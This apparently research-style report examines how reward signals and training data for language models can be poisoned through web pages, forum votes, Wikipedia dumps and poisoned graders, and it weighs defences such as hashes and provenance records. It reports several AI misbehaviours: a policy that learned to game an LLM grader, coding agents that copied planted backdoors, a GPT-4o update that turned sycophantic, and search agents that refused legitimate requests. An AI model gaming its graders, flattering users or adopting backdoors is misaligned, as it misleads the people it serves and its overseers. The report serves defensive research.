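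*Golden Goose*, by Lu and colleagues, has a different weakness. The method removes sentences from a page and asks the model to pick them out from nine options. A model that guesses blindly is right one time in nine, which gives it an 85% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, so a false passage would usually get some reinforcement. For web pages, the pipeline also removes questions that the model answers correctly in all 16 attempts. A question with a false answer would seem difficult, so it would stay in. However, the model has to choose the text that fits the passage, so it might learn to follow an author's argument without believing it.

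Some checks don't rely on the page. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a project to train a model for science and mathematics, found errors in its original answer keys. It therefore had one model solve each question afresh and another compare the solution with the key. A model that knows about boiling would usually contradict the guide. But *Aryabhata 2* keeps a question if any solution agrees with the key, and the last stage allows 16 attempts. If the solving model repeats the false claim with probability q, the question survives that stage with probability

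P(kept) = 1 − (1 − q)^16

When q is 5%, this is 56%. The rule makes sense for hard mathematics problems, where a model may find the right answer only once, but it is too lenient for a popular misconception.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues instead replace the reference answer during training with the model's own most common answer, if that answer has been growing more common and was also the majority answer in earlier rounds. This would probably correct the claim about boiling, but it would help little with a new product that the model knows only from the seller's pages.

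Checking against independent sources would catch the false claim about boiling, since any official guide to drinking water contradicts it. But for an obscure product, the other sources might be copies of the same advertisement.

### Tests that reward a backdoor

The closest thing to a direct test is *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), which studies coding agents that rewrite their own tools and use a benchmark to judge the results. The researchers poisoned the benchmark. Unlike in RLVR, the score changes the agent's tools but not the underlying model's parameters.

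In the first version, the benchmark didn't explicitly reward the backdoor. Neither of the two models tested developed tools that inserted it by default, but one, Qwen3.5-397B, twice developed tools that copied the backdoor when the existing code contained it. The researchers then added hidden tests that a program could pass only if it included the backdoor. In two reported cases, the agents worked out why they were failing, but after four rounds of changes they still hadn't adopted a general rule to add the backdoor.

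A less conspicuous bad habit spread to new tasks more easily. Another poisoned benchmark led agents to read configuration files unsafely, and they kept doing so on new tasks where the safe way would have worked. This fits the finding in *LLM Hypnosis* that making a model prefer insecure code was easier than teaching it an invented fact.

Poisoned repositories, the folders that hold a software project, can also mislead agents that are already trained. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 384 poisoned repositories and tested 12 models. They report that their automated attack succeeded over 60% of the time and conclude that even commercial agents fail to defend themselves.

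*Trojan Horse* doesn't train a model on the results. But if a developer used such a repository for RLVR, and the tests checked only whether the program worked, a working program with a backdoor would earn full reward. This scenario is an inference. It resembles the attack by Guo and colleagues, in which a check that hasn't been tampered with rewards harmful behaviour because the behaviour comes with a right answer.

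### Poisoned AI graders

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned graders that score responses from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on scored responses and trained a second model to put a trigger in everything it wrote. They then compared the scores that a clean grader and a poisoned grader gave the second model's responses. The table shows the results when the trigger was a rare word and the nominal poisoning rate was 10%.

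| What the attacker controls | Average score from the clean grader | Average score from the poisoned grader | Top scores from the poisoned grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Text and scores | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| Text, scores and the choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

With 80 test prompts, 1.25% is a single response. The paper's most striking result, that poisoning 1% of the data triples the score, assumes the full access in the table's last row.

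Tong and colleagues call the first row "web poisoning" because someone who publishes text can't choose the score it will get. They inserted the trigger only into responses that already had the top score. The average score rose by one point, or 20% of the scale, with one of the three triggers, but fell slightly when the trigger was a writing style or a sentence structure.

The experiment may understate what such an attacker could do. The researchers added the trigger only to top-scoring responses in a random subset of the data. Such responses make up about a fifth of the dataset, so if the subset was a tenth of the data, the trigger reached only about 2% of the examples. But the test also favored the attacker by putting the text straight into the grader's fine-tuning data. The researchers justify this setup on the grounds that websites crawled for pretraining are easy to poison, but they don't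 test poison planted at that stage.

Tong and colleagues also tested averaging the parameters of two graders as a defence. This reduced the share of top scores from 93.8% to zero in the strongest attack. In the web setting, the score barely changed, going from 2.33 to 2.38.

They didn't use a poisoned grader to train a policy. To benefit from the planted preference, a policy would first have to produce the trigger by chance. Policies can also find grader weaknesses that nobody planted. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o marked responses consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, as correct up to 35% of the time. Two open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters accepted the words "Thought process:" as an answer in 60% to 90% of cases. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a policy that learned to exploit this weakness during training and ended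 up writing little besides such openings.

But a policy is likely to write "Thought process:" anyway, while it might never write a made-up word. It would more easily discover a planted preference for a well-known brand.

### Biases that a grader inherits

An attacker may not need access to the grader's own training data, because a grader, like a reward model, could inherit a bias from the web text used in pretraining. Whether this works depends on how much text it takes to plant the bias, whether the bias survives later training, and whether it affects the scores.

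Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

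The number of poisoned documents needed probably stays nearly constant because no clean document contains the trigger. The result may therefore not carry over to a preference between two well-known printers, which clean documents also discuss. Souly and colleagues tested only triggers, and they didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that a commercial model goes through. In a related experiment, though, further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

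*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poisoning survives later training. Models with up to 7 billion parameters were pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then given supervised fine-tuning and DPO with clean data. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect, while the attempt to unlock harmful answers failed. One attack used a trigger to make the model write gibberish, and another used one to make it repeat its prompt. The third needed no trigger and made the model favour one product over another or make false comparisons, such as saying that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

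The bias without a trigger is the most relevant to graders, because it could affect every comparison between the two products. That attack used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, which is as much text as two million comments of 50 tokens each. The gibberish attack still worked at 0.001%, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test the other attacks at that rate.

Their result is hard to reconcile with that of Graf and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning removed most of a similar bias in their larger models. Both teams tested biases such as preferring Citroën over Renault, with poisoning rates of up to 0.1%. Whether such a bias persists may depend on details of the later training that neither team isolated.

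Nobody appears to have shown that a bias from pretraining text can pass into a reward. Souly et al. and Zhang et al. measured what the poisoned models wrote or the probabilities they assigned to sentences, but didn't use the models as graders. A fairly simple experiment could test this by taking a model with a planted preference for HP printers, having it score pairs of answers that differ only in the brand they recommend, and training a policy on the scores. Zhang et al. planned to release 105 of their models, which would make a good starting point.

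Even a slight bias in the scores could matter, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group. Suppose a policy writes eight equally good answers to a question about printers. Four recommend HP and score 0.71, while four recommend Epson and score 0.70. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores were 0.9 and 0.1. In practice, answers also differ in quality, and if those differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, a bias of 0.01 shifts the average advantage by only about 0.1. But the bias pushes in the same direction every time, whereas random differences tend to cancel out. These figures are calculated from the formula, and no experiment has tested the effect with an inherited bias.

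### Graders that search the web

An attacker can influence a grader more directly if it looks up facts while it scores, because the planted page only has to be online during the search and appear in the results. One page could also influence the scores for many related questions, whereas a false reference answer applies to only one.

There seem to be no published attacks on such graders, but *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested the closest equivalent by measuring how manipulated web content affects AI agents that search the web and recommend things to users. The tests covered five kinds of attack and 13 backends, the systems that power the agents. An agent's vulnerability depended most on its backend. Some attacks that seemed to have failed still shifted the agent's answer, and some agents were so cautious that they refused legitimate requests.

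Both problems could be worse in a grader. A person may not care if a manipulated page makes a recommendation slightly warmer, but a slightly higher score can change which response training reinforces. A grader that distrusts too many pages could mark accurate answers as unsupported. These are inferences, since an agent advising users has a different task from a grader checking a response against documents.

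The ranking of search results is another possible target. Tong and colleagues poisoned a small model that ranks retrieved documents. After they added a trigger word to a tenth of its 200,000 training passages, the model ranked a document containing the trigger first for 96.9% of test queries, compared with 0.7% for the clean model. A grader that reads only the first few results would then see the attacker's page almost every time, even if the grader were unbiased. But the experiment required access to the ranking model's training data, which publishing a page doesn't provide.

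If the policy also searches the web, it could read the same page as the grader and repeat the false claim, which the grader would then approve. Training can reinforce a false answer only after the policy produces it, and the page would remove that obstacle by supplying the answer. Separate search indexes for the policy and the grader would make this less likely, but they wouldn't help if both included the page.

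Attacks on a live search are also harder to investigate than false reference answers, which stay in the dataset. A page that a grader read during training may be gone a week later, and unless the developer saved a copy, nobody can tell why a particular response got a high score.

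## Has it happened outside the laboratory?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider corrupting a reward signal through public web data. Carlini and colleagues looked for past takeovers of domains in image datasets and found nothing malicious, but those datasets don't supply rewards. A few real events meet some of the four conditions for a successful attack.

| Event | Did an outsider plant content? | Did a developer collect and keep it? | Did it change a reward? | Did it change a model? |
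|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No, ordinary users rated answers | Yes, inside its own product | Yes | Yes, along with other causes |
| Pravda network | Yes | A public archive did; developers unknown | No evidence | Unproven |
| State media | Governments published it, mostly for human readers | Yes, for pretraining | Not tested | Yes, through pretraining |
| Companies posting on Reddit | Yes | Unknown | No evidence | No evidence |

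### A reward shifted by user ratings

In late April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

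Ratings from the general public therefore probably helped change the behaviour of a widely used commercial model. Nobody seems to have done this on purpose, and the ratings came from inside the product rather than from the web. OpenAI doesn't attribute the change to the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more generally that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

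OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. The model generally did well in tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to go ahead. The trial with users had the same weakness as the training, because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

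OpenAI recognised the problem within a few days of making the model public. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Sycophancy is easy to notice because it can appear in a conversation about anything. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a simulated attacker used ratings to favour false claims. If someone had used ratings in the same way to favour one brand of printer, far fewer conversations would have shown the effect.

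### The Pravda network and its critics

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. The nonprofit called this tactic "LLM grooming".

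In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network, which had published about 3.6 million articles. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots accepted the claims in 33.5% of cases, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave inconclusive answers in the rest. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented the result as a training data problem, but a chatbot that can search the web may repeat an article it was never trained on.

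*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes both the size of the problem and its cause. Its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and most of those 34 treated the claim as unverified or linked it to disinformation. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters.

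The researchers attribute their results to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mainly poor ones. Of the 34 citations, 14 appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in answers to questions that closely matched Pravda stories. None appeared in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers argue that if the network had influenced the chatbots broadly, the citations would have been spread across all kinds of questions.

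This argument doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist could choose obscure subjects for their lack of competition. The paper accepts that somebody can create a data void on purpose, and the security publication Lawfare argues that both accidental and deliberate cases occur. The study was also small, and its researchers asked all the questions in English on a single day.

A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during the 2026 Latvian election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers to questions in Russian, but in only 9.8% for English and 4.0% for Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to these sources, and most of the others led to openly Russian state media and institutions.

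The share didn't rise as the election approached, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants choose sources rather than a coordinated campaign. Their results don't fit the data void explanation well either, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. But the two studies may be describing different things, since a large state broadcaster doesn't need a data void to be cited and an obscure Pravda story may.

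Other audits found Russian sources in chatbots' answers. The think tank ISD tested four chatbots in five languages on the war in Ukraine, and almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Another think tank, Demos, tested five models on claims from one organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Demos drew particular attention to "RAG poisoning", its term for placing false material on credible-looking sites where chatbots will find it when they search.

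None of these audits shows that a model learned anything from the network during training. A citation is evidence that the model retrieved a page, and a false answer without a citation could come from training, a search, or fabrication.

### Propaganda that a model did learn

Investigators can distinguish what a model learned in training from what it retrieves by testing a base model, one that has only been pretrained, without a search tool. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, giving the model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue with the original text.

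Meta's model continued a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster. But it couldn't continue articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta may have filtered out those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the text.

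The investigators couldn't test the Pravda network in the same way, because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. They found that Common Crawl's holdings from the network's English-language site grew from 37 pages in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Even if a single crawl of two billion pages contained all 40,000, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

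DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data, citing Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model. That experiment used a trigger that appeared in no clean document, whereas many honest pages discuss the war in Ukraine. Also, a model that recites an article when given its first sentence would not necessarily present its story as true to someone who asked about the laboratories.

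There is better evidence that state media can change a model's ordinary answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies and conclude that government control of the media already influences models through their training data. In two of the studies, commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models completed phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the older ones had. That could partly be because newer models memorise more text of every kind.

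Few outsiders could match the volume of text that state media publishes in places where little else is published. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. All of this evidence concerns pretraining text, and these studies didn't measure rewards.

Developers don't seem to have filtered out much of this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data and knew of no other language model developers who had done so before. Commercial laboratories may have done so without disclosing it.

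The Pravda network's claims could also reach reward data through Wikipedia. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* counted more than 1,900 links to the network's sites across 44 language versions of Wikipedia, about half of them in Russian. An editor who cited a Pravda article may also have repeated false claims from it, which could then end up in a reference answer. This is an inference, and no one has reported an example.

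### Companies that post for chatbots

Businesses have been planting content on forums to influence what chatbots recommend. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators of a Reddit community about biohacking had banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies selling these products were using the community to get into AI search results. A general surge of interest in peptides and a large number of AI-written posts had also contributed to the decision.

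One of the moderators later described a suspected case to 404 Media, which reported it in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Somebody asked for advice about their cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app. After other users replied, the poster edited in a link to the app. The moderator believed the app's makers were behind the post and had used bots to write some of the comments, but this remains an accusation.

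The order of events is similar to that in the hypothetical onion soup example, where the recipe's author waits for honest votes before adding an advertisement. Some forum data probably already contains posts like this, even if the companies involved don't know about reward models.

These companies can observe only retrieval. A marketer told Bloomberg, in an article that The Star republished, that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day of their creation. That is far too soon for a developer to have collected the posts, trained a model on them and released it. Reddit had already taken down some of the same posts. The marketer said her response was to keep publishing new ones so that there would always be something left to cite.

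### Cheaper ways to influence a chatbot

Someone who only wants an AI to recommend something has little reason to attack its reward signal, because altering the web pages it reads is more direct. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this approach in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, using AI agents that search the web many times and write a report. The agents often returned to the same few forum threads and Wikipedia pages for related questions, so one altered page could affect the reports on all those questions.

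The researchers didn't post anything online. They intercepted the search results and added a short recommendation to one of them before the agent read it. In one example, 12 words praising an invented restaurant led an agent to describe it as "highly recommended". The chance that a report mentions the planted name is

P(mention) = P(the agent receives the altered text) × P(mention, if it does)

Agents received the planted text in 57% to 76% of runs. When they did, adding as few as 13 words to one result led them to mention the planted name in 38% to 51% of reports. If these two rates were 60% and 45%, for example, the name would appear in 27% of all reports.

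These results come from open research systems, because testing commercial ones would have required posting false recommendations on real websites. But Zhang and colleagues found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports led to pages that users can write or edit. In their harder test, with 460 questions about risky supplements, altering a single page made the agent recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. On a real site, moderators might delete such text before any agent read it.

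Writing thirteen words is far less work than casting the 150,000 or more votes it might take to poison 0.5% of WorldPM's pairs. The gap is smaller for a narrow topic, where as few as 42 votes could reverse a local majority. But even if the votes worked, the attacker could wait many months to see a result and would struggle to tell whether the votes had caused it. Someone who plants a page for retrieval can ask the chatbot the next day and try again if it didn't work.

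Marketers have good reasons to prefer the quick route. They need results to show clients, and investors are already funding them. The Bloomberg article in The Star reports that one marketing firm focused on AI had reached a valuation of over $1 billion. The results in *Best-of-Venom* suggest that a poisoned reward might even help their competitors.

Reward poisoning makes more sense for a patient attacker, because its effect could outlast the planted page and reach conversations in which the chatbot never searches. That might appeal to a government, or to people who want to damage AI models rather than promote something. A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning has gained 46,000 followers since January 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). But the success the article describes was again in search, where DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated a false claim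 that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

### How much the lack of cases tells us

If attackers had succeeded in poisoning a reward k times, and each attack had an independent probability d of becoming public, the chance that nobody would have heard of any would be

P(no known case) = (1 − d)^k

If ten attacks had succeeded and each had a 5% chance of being discovered, there would be a 60% chance that none had been discovered. If each had a 50% chance of being discovered, that would fall to 0.1%. These figures are invented, but they show that the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have happened, unless attacks are fairly easy to discover.

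People would probably notice an attack that changed a popular chatbot's behaviour on every subject. Users and OpenAI noticed the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, so it is unlikely that many attacks of that size have gone unseen. An attack that gave a chatbot a slight preference for one supplement would be harder to notice. The preference might appear in a tiny fraction of conversations, and the people who saw it would have no reason to find it strange.

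Even someone who suspected such a preference would have trouble tracing it, because honest reviews, pretraining text, a search result or a poisoned reward could all lead to the same recommendation. Investigators can look for propaganda in Common Crawl because the archive is public, but they can't inspect the comparisons and reference answers used to train a commercial chatbot. The developer can, if it has kept them, but it would have little incentive to announce that it had found planted votes.

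## Can provenance checks and collection rules keep poison out?

Developers can keep some poison out of web data before training begins by checking whether a file has changed since it was first collected and by setting rules for what to collect. Both methods depend on provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from, when it was collected and whether it has changed since. Such checks work well against an attacker who swaps the content of a page, but they do little about someone who posts a false claim and leaves it there.

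### Checking that a file hasn't changed

In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what a web address serves after a dataset has listed it, for example by buying an expired domain. A cryptographic hash can expose the change. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string of characters. Altering a single pixel of an image produces a completely different string, and an attacker has no practical way to make a different image with the same hash. Carlini and colleagues propose that whoever compiles a dataset should compute each image's hash when collecting it and publish the hash next to the address. Anyone who downloads the image later recomputes the hash and discards the image if it doesn't match.

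A hash check only works if people run it. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, already had hashes when the team studied them, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them, and PubFig's users had to run a separate script to do it. LAION-5B also came with hashes, but they covered each image's address and caption rather than the picture, which is the part a domain's owner can change.

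After the researchers' warning, CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B began to include hashes of the images. The researchers also added a check, off by default, to the download program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

A strict hash check throws away a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of CC-3M with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched the original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly two-thirds of what was available. Most of these changes were probably harmless, since websites often resize or compress their pictures. The team's search for hijacked domains in this dataset had also found only a speculator's advertisements.

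A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because it gives similar results for pictures that look alike. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can exploit this tolerance by adjusting a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's. A tolerant check would be even weaker for text, because "boiling kills parasites" and "boiling doesn't kill parasites" are almost the same string of letters.

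A hash also has to be computed before the attack. If a maintainer computes it years after listing an address, it will match whatever the address served on the day it was computed, even if that content was already poisoned. The original image files of LAION-400M no longer existed when Carlini and colleagues studied the dataset, so its hashes presumably come from later downloads.

Preference datasets can often avoid the problem by including the text itself, as the best-known forum-based ones do. *LitBench-Test*, which lists pairs of Reddit stories by ID only, could include a hash of each story. Checking the hashes would discard a larger share of the data than it does for single images, because a pair is useless if either story has changed. If authors had edited 10% of the stories, 19% of the pairs would fail the check (1 − 0.9²).

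Hashes would stop the attack in the onion soup example, where a comment's author adds praise for a brand of pan after the dataset has listed the comment. But if the author praises the pan from the start and gets three fake votes, the text never changes, so every check succeeds and the false preference goes into training. A hash proves that a post is unchanged, not that its author or voters were honest. Hashes also wouldn't have exposed the invented answers that the StackExchange company put into its own data dumps in 2025, because any hashes the company published for those files would have matched.

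### Making snapshots harder to time

Hashes don't help against frontrunning either, because the false sentence is already in the official Wikipedia dump and every copy has the same hash. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest two ways to force an attacker to keep an edit online longer.

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, could copy the articles in random order. The attacker would then know which day the dump would reach an article, but not which hour. If volunteers take Δ hours on average to undo vandalism and the dump takes D hours, the defence protects this share of articles:

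share protected = 1 − Δ / D

For English Wikipedia, Δ was about 2.5 hours, and the researchers estimated that spreading a dump over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles. This would take little extra time, since the English dump already took nearly a day. Dumps of smaller Wikipedias finish sooner, so they would have to run more slowly. By the same formula, a five-hour dump with the same Δ would protect only 50% of articles.

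Random order would cut an attacker's chance of success by about two-thirds, from a rough estimate of 32% to the unprotected 10.5%. The 32% is the share of undone edits that last more than an hour, about as long as an attacker needed. The same researchers calculated a success rate of only 6.5% for an attack on the fixed order, but that estimate is deliberately low. Random order would do less for quiet articles, where vandalism lasts longer, and an attacker with several accounts could keep restoring a sentence that volunteers had removed.

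Wikimedia could also copy the articles for each dump, wait a day, apply the corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime, and then publish. Volunteers undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's wait would cut the share that ends up in the dump from 50% to 10%. Accepting corrections from everyone would let an attacker use the wait to delete true sentences. These percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually undid, and waiting doesn't remove a subtle falsehood that nobody notices.

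Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Wikimedia has since changed its dumps, but apparently for other reasons. It dropped the mid-month dump in January 2026 and released a new export system, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. An earlier entry, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, gives the aims as guaranteed service levels and retiring the old exports. Neither entry mentions poisoning, random order or a review period.

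The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now labels the old text dumps as deprecated, but a Wikimedia developer wrote in the tracker that there was no plan to remove the old file containing just the articles and a few related kinds of page. Anyone who trains on that file still depends on the old process.

The change halves the number of dumps an attacker can target each month. Wikimedia also stopped the dump due on January 20 without notice, which broke some volunteers' programs and would have foiled an attacker who had planned for that date.

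The design of the new exports suggests that they might be easier to target in another respect. They draw on a table of current page text that Wikimedia updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. If an export takes every article from the table as it stood at one moment, an attacker only has to know that moment and no longer has to predict when a process will reach a particular article. The design also suggests that a review period could be simpler to add, because a related table of page histories now receives edits hourly, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

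### Treating comments separately

An ordinary crawled page has no trusted original to compare it with and no volunteers to correct it. Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments reach training data, proposed several rules for such pages but didn't test them.

Developers could remove comments when they extract a page's text, or filter them separately by quality or age. If a program removed 90% of comments (an invented figure), the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds would fall from 0.13% to 0.013%. An attacker who wanted 250 comments in the data would then have to try about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. Removing comments would help with questions generated from news articles, which lose little without them, but would be useless for preference pairs from forums, because only the question in each thread would remain.

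Another proposal is to flag pages that let people post without an account, or to give those pages less weight in training. This makes the easiest targets less useful to an attacker. However, only 23% of the pages with comments accepted anonymous posts, so an attacker willing to create accounts could still post on most of the others.

Developers could also compare crawls of the same page from different months and treat newly added comments as riskier. This might reveal similar comments added to thousands of pages. But honest readers also comment after an article appears, so many flagged comments would be harmless. The comparison is also impossible for pages crawled only once.

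Website owners can also act by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post, and looking for repetitive comments. They already have a reason to, because spam annoys their readers. WordPress, a publishing system, runs a significant share of the pages with comments, so a change there could protect many sites at once.

For data that has no trusted source, Carlini and colleagues suggest relying on agreement, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, which some attackers can do. The Pravda network, for example, republishes Russian state media on about 150 sites. For a factual claim, the developer would need to count independent sources, treating all copies of an article as one source. The rule would also exclude true information that only one site has published, such as the answer to an unusual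 programming question.

### Rules for votes

The same ideas could apply to forum votes. The table below is entirely inference, because nobody seems to have tested any of its rules on preference data.

| Rule | What it would hinder | What it would cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore votes from new accounts | Accounts created for an attack | Votes from honest newcomers | Old accounts that an attacker has bought or prepared |
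| Limit how many votes count per account | A few accounts reversing many pairs | Votes from the most active users | An attacker with many accounts |
| Ignore votes cast shortly before a snapshot | Votes timed for the snapshot | The newest answers | Fake votes that the forum never cancels |
| Set aside pairs with a sudden run of votes | Many accounts voting together | Answers that became popular overnight for good reasons | Two or three votes spread over months |
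| Drop answers that their authors edited after most votes arrived | Advertisements added to a popular answer | Answers with honest corrections | Answers that contained the advertisement from the start |

Limiting the number of votes counted from each account would hamper a broad attack much more than a narrow one. Reversing the 21 pairs in the earlier example takes at most 63 votes, which two accounts could supply even if only 100 votes per account counted. Reversing 75,000 pairs takes at least 150,000 votes, which would require 1,500 accounts under the same limit. A limit of five votes would force the narrow attacker to use 13 accounts, but it would also discard much of the voting by a forum's regular users.

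Developers can't apply most of these rules by themselves. A forum records which account cast each vote and when, whereas the Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains only the score and posting time of each comment. A developer with a licence could ask the forum to recalculate the scores under agreed rules. The forum wouldn't have to reveal how anyone voted.

A developer with two snapshots can also keep only the pairs in which the same answer leads in both. Suppose an answer has led another by 9 votes to 8 for years. An attacker adds three votes to the second answer just before a December dump, and the forum cancels them in January. In the March dump, the original answer leads again, so the developer drops the pair instead of training on the wrong label. This rule resembles holding a Wikipedia dump for review.

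Comparing snapshots fails if the fake votes survive until March. It also removes pairs whose order honest voters have changed, which will mostly be pairs with a narrow lead. That is a loss, because Wang and colleagues found such pairs about as useful for training as those with a wide lead. A developer could limit the loss by applying the rule only to topics where somebody has a motive to cheat, such as product recommendations.

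### Signing the data and recording its history

A hash can't protect a dataset from someone who can replace both the file and the published hash. A digital signature is harder to forge, because making one requires a secret key. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends signatures for training data, including the data for RLHF. It recommends that organisations sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision.

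The agencies also recommend a signed ledger where people can add entries but can't secretly remove them. If someone crops an image, for instance, the new version gets its own entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the organisation checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, it stops the run and audits the whole database.

In most experiments with poisoned preferences, the attacker edits a finished dataset. Signatures would expose those edits if they were made after the dataset was signed. But a forum voter acts before the data is collected, so the developer copies the false label along with all the others and signs it without knowing it is false.

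Carlini and colleagues would go further and publish every dataset's addresses, captions and hashes in a public log. Their model is certificate transparency, a system that publicly records the security certificates websites use. People could use the log to confirm that they had all received the same version of a dataset, so a compromised maintainer couldn't give one company an altered copy unnoticed. The log could also help people find wrong captions and expired domains over time. It would reveal fake votes only if it recorded how the scores had changed and somebody recognised the pattern.

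A record of each comparison's origin is most useful after an attack. If a forum announces that it has broken up a voting ring, a developer who knows each comparison's thread and date can remove the affected comparisons and retrain the reward model. Without that record, the developer has to discard all the forum's data or leave the poison in.

For this purpose, each forum pair would need the addresses of both answers, their text and scores, the time of copying and any edits. Public datasets keep different parts of this record:

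- The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has the text, scores and posting times, but doesn't show whether an author rewrote a comment after people had voted on it.
- *LitBench-Test* has the comment IDs and the labels, so users can trace a story but can't tell whether it has changed.
- The Pushshift archive of Reddit, which is raw material for such datasets, has a retrieval time for every entry. That makes it possible to tell how long a comment had been collecting votes when Pushshift copied it.

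These are only examples, and no published audit seems to have compared preference datasets on these points. Developers of commercial models document their data even less thoroughly.

### What official guidance and the law ask for

The guidance from the NSA and its partners is voluntary and mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as government agencies and defence contractors. It includes most of the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed, such as hashes, random snapshot order and a freeze for review. The NSA and its partners also ask organisations to protect user feedback as carefully as other training data, which would cover the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used in GPT-4o. The guidance's description of Wikipedia's dumps as twice-monthly is out of date.

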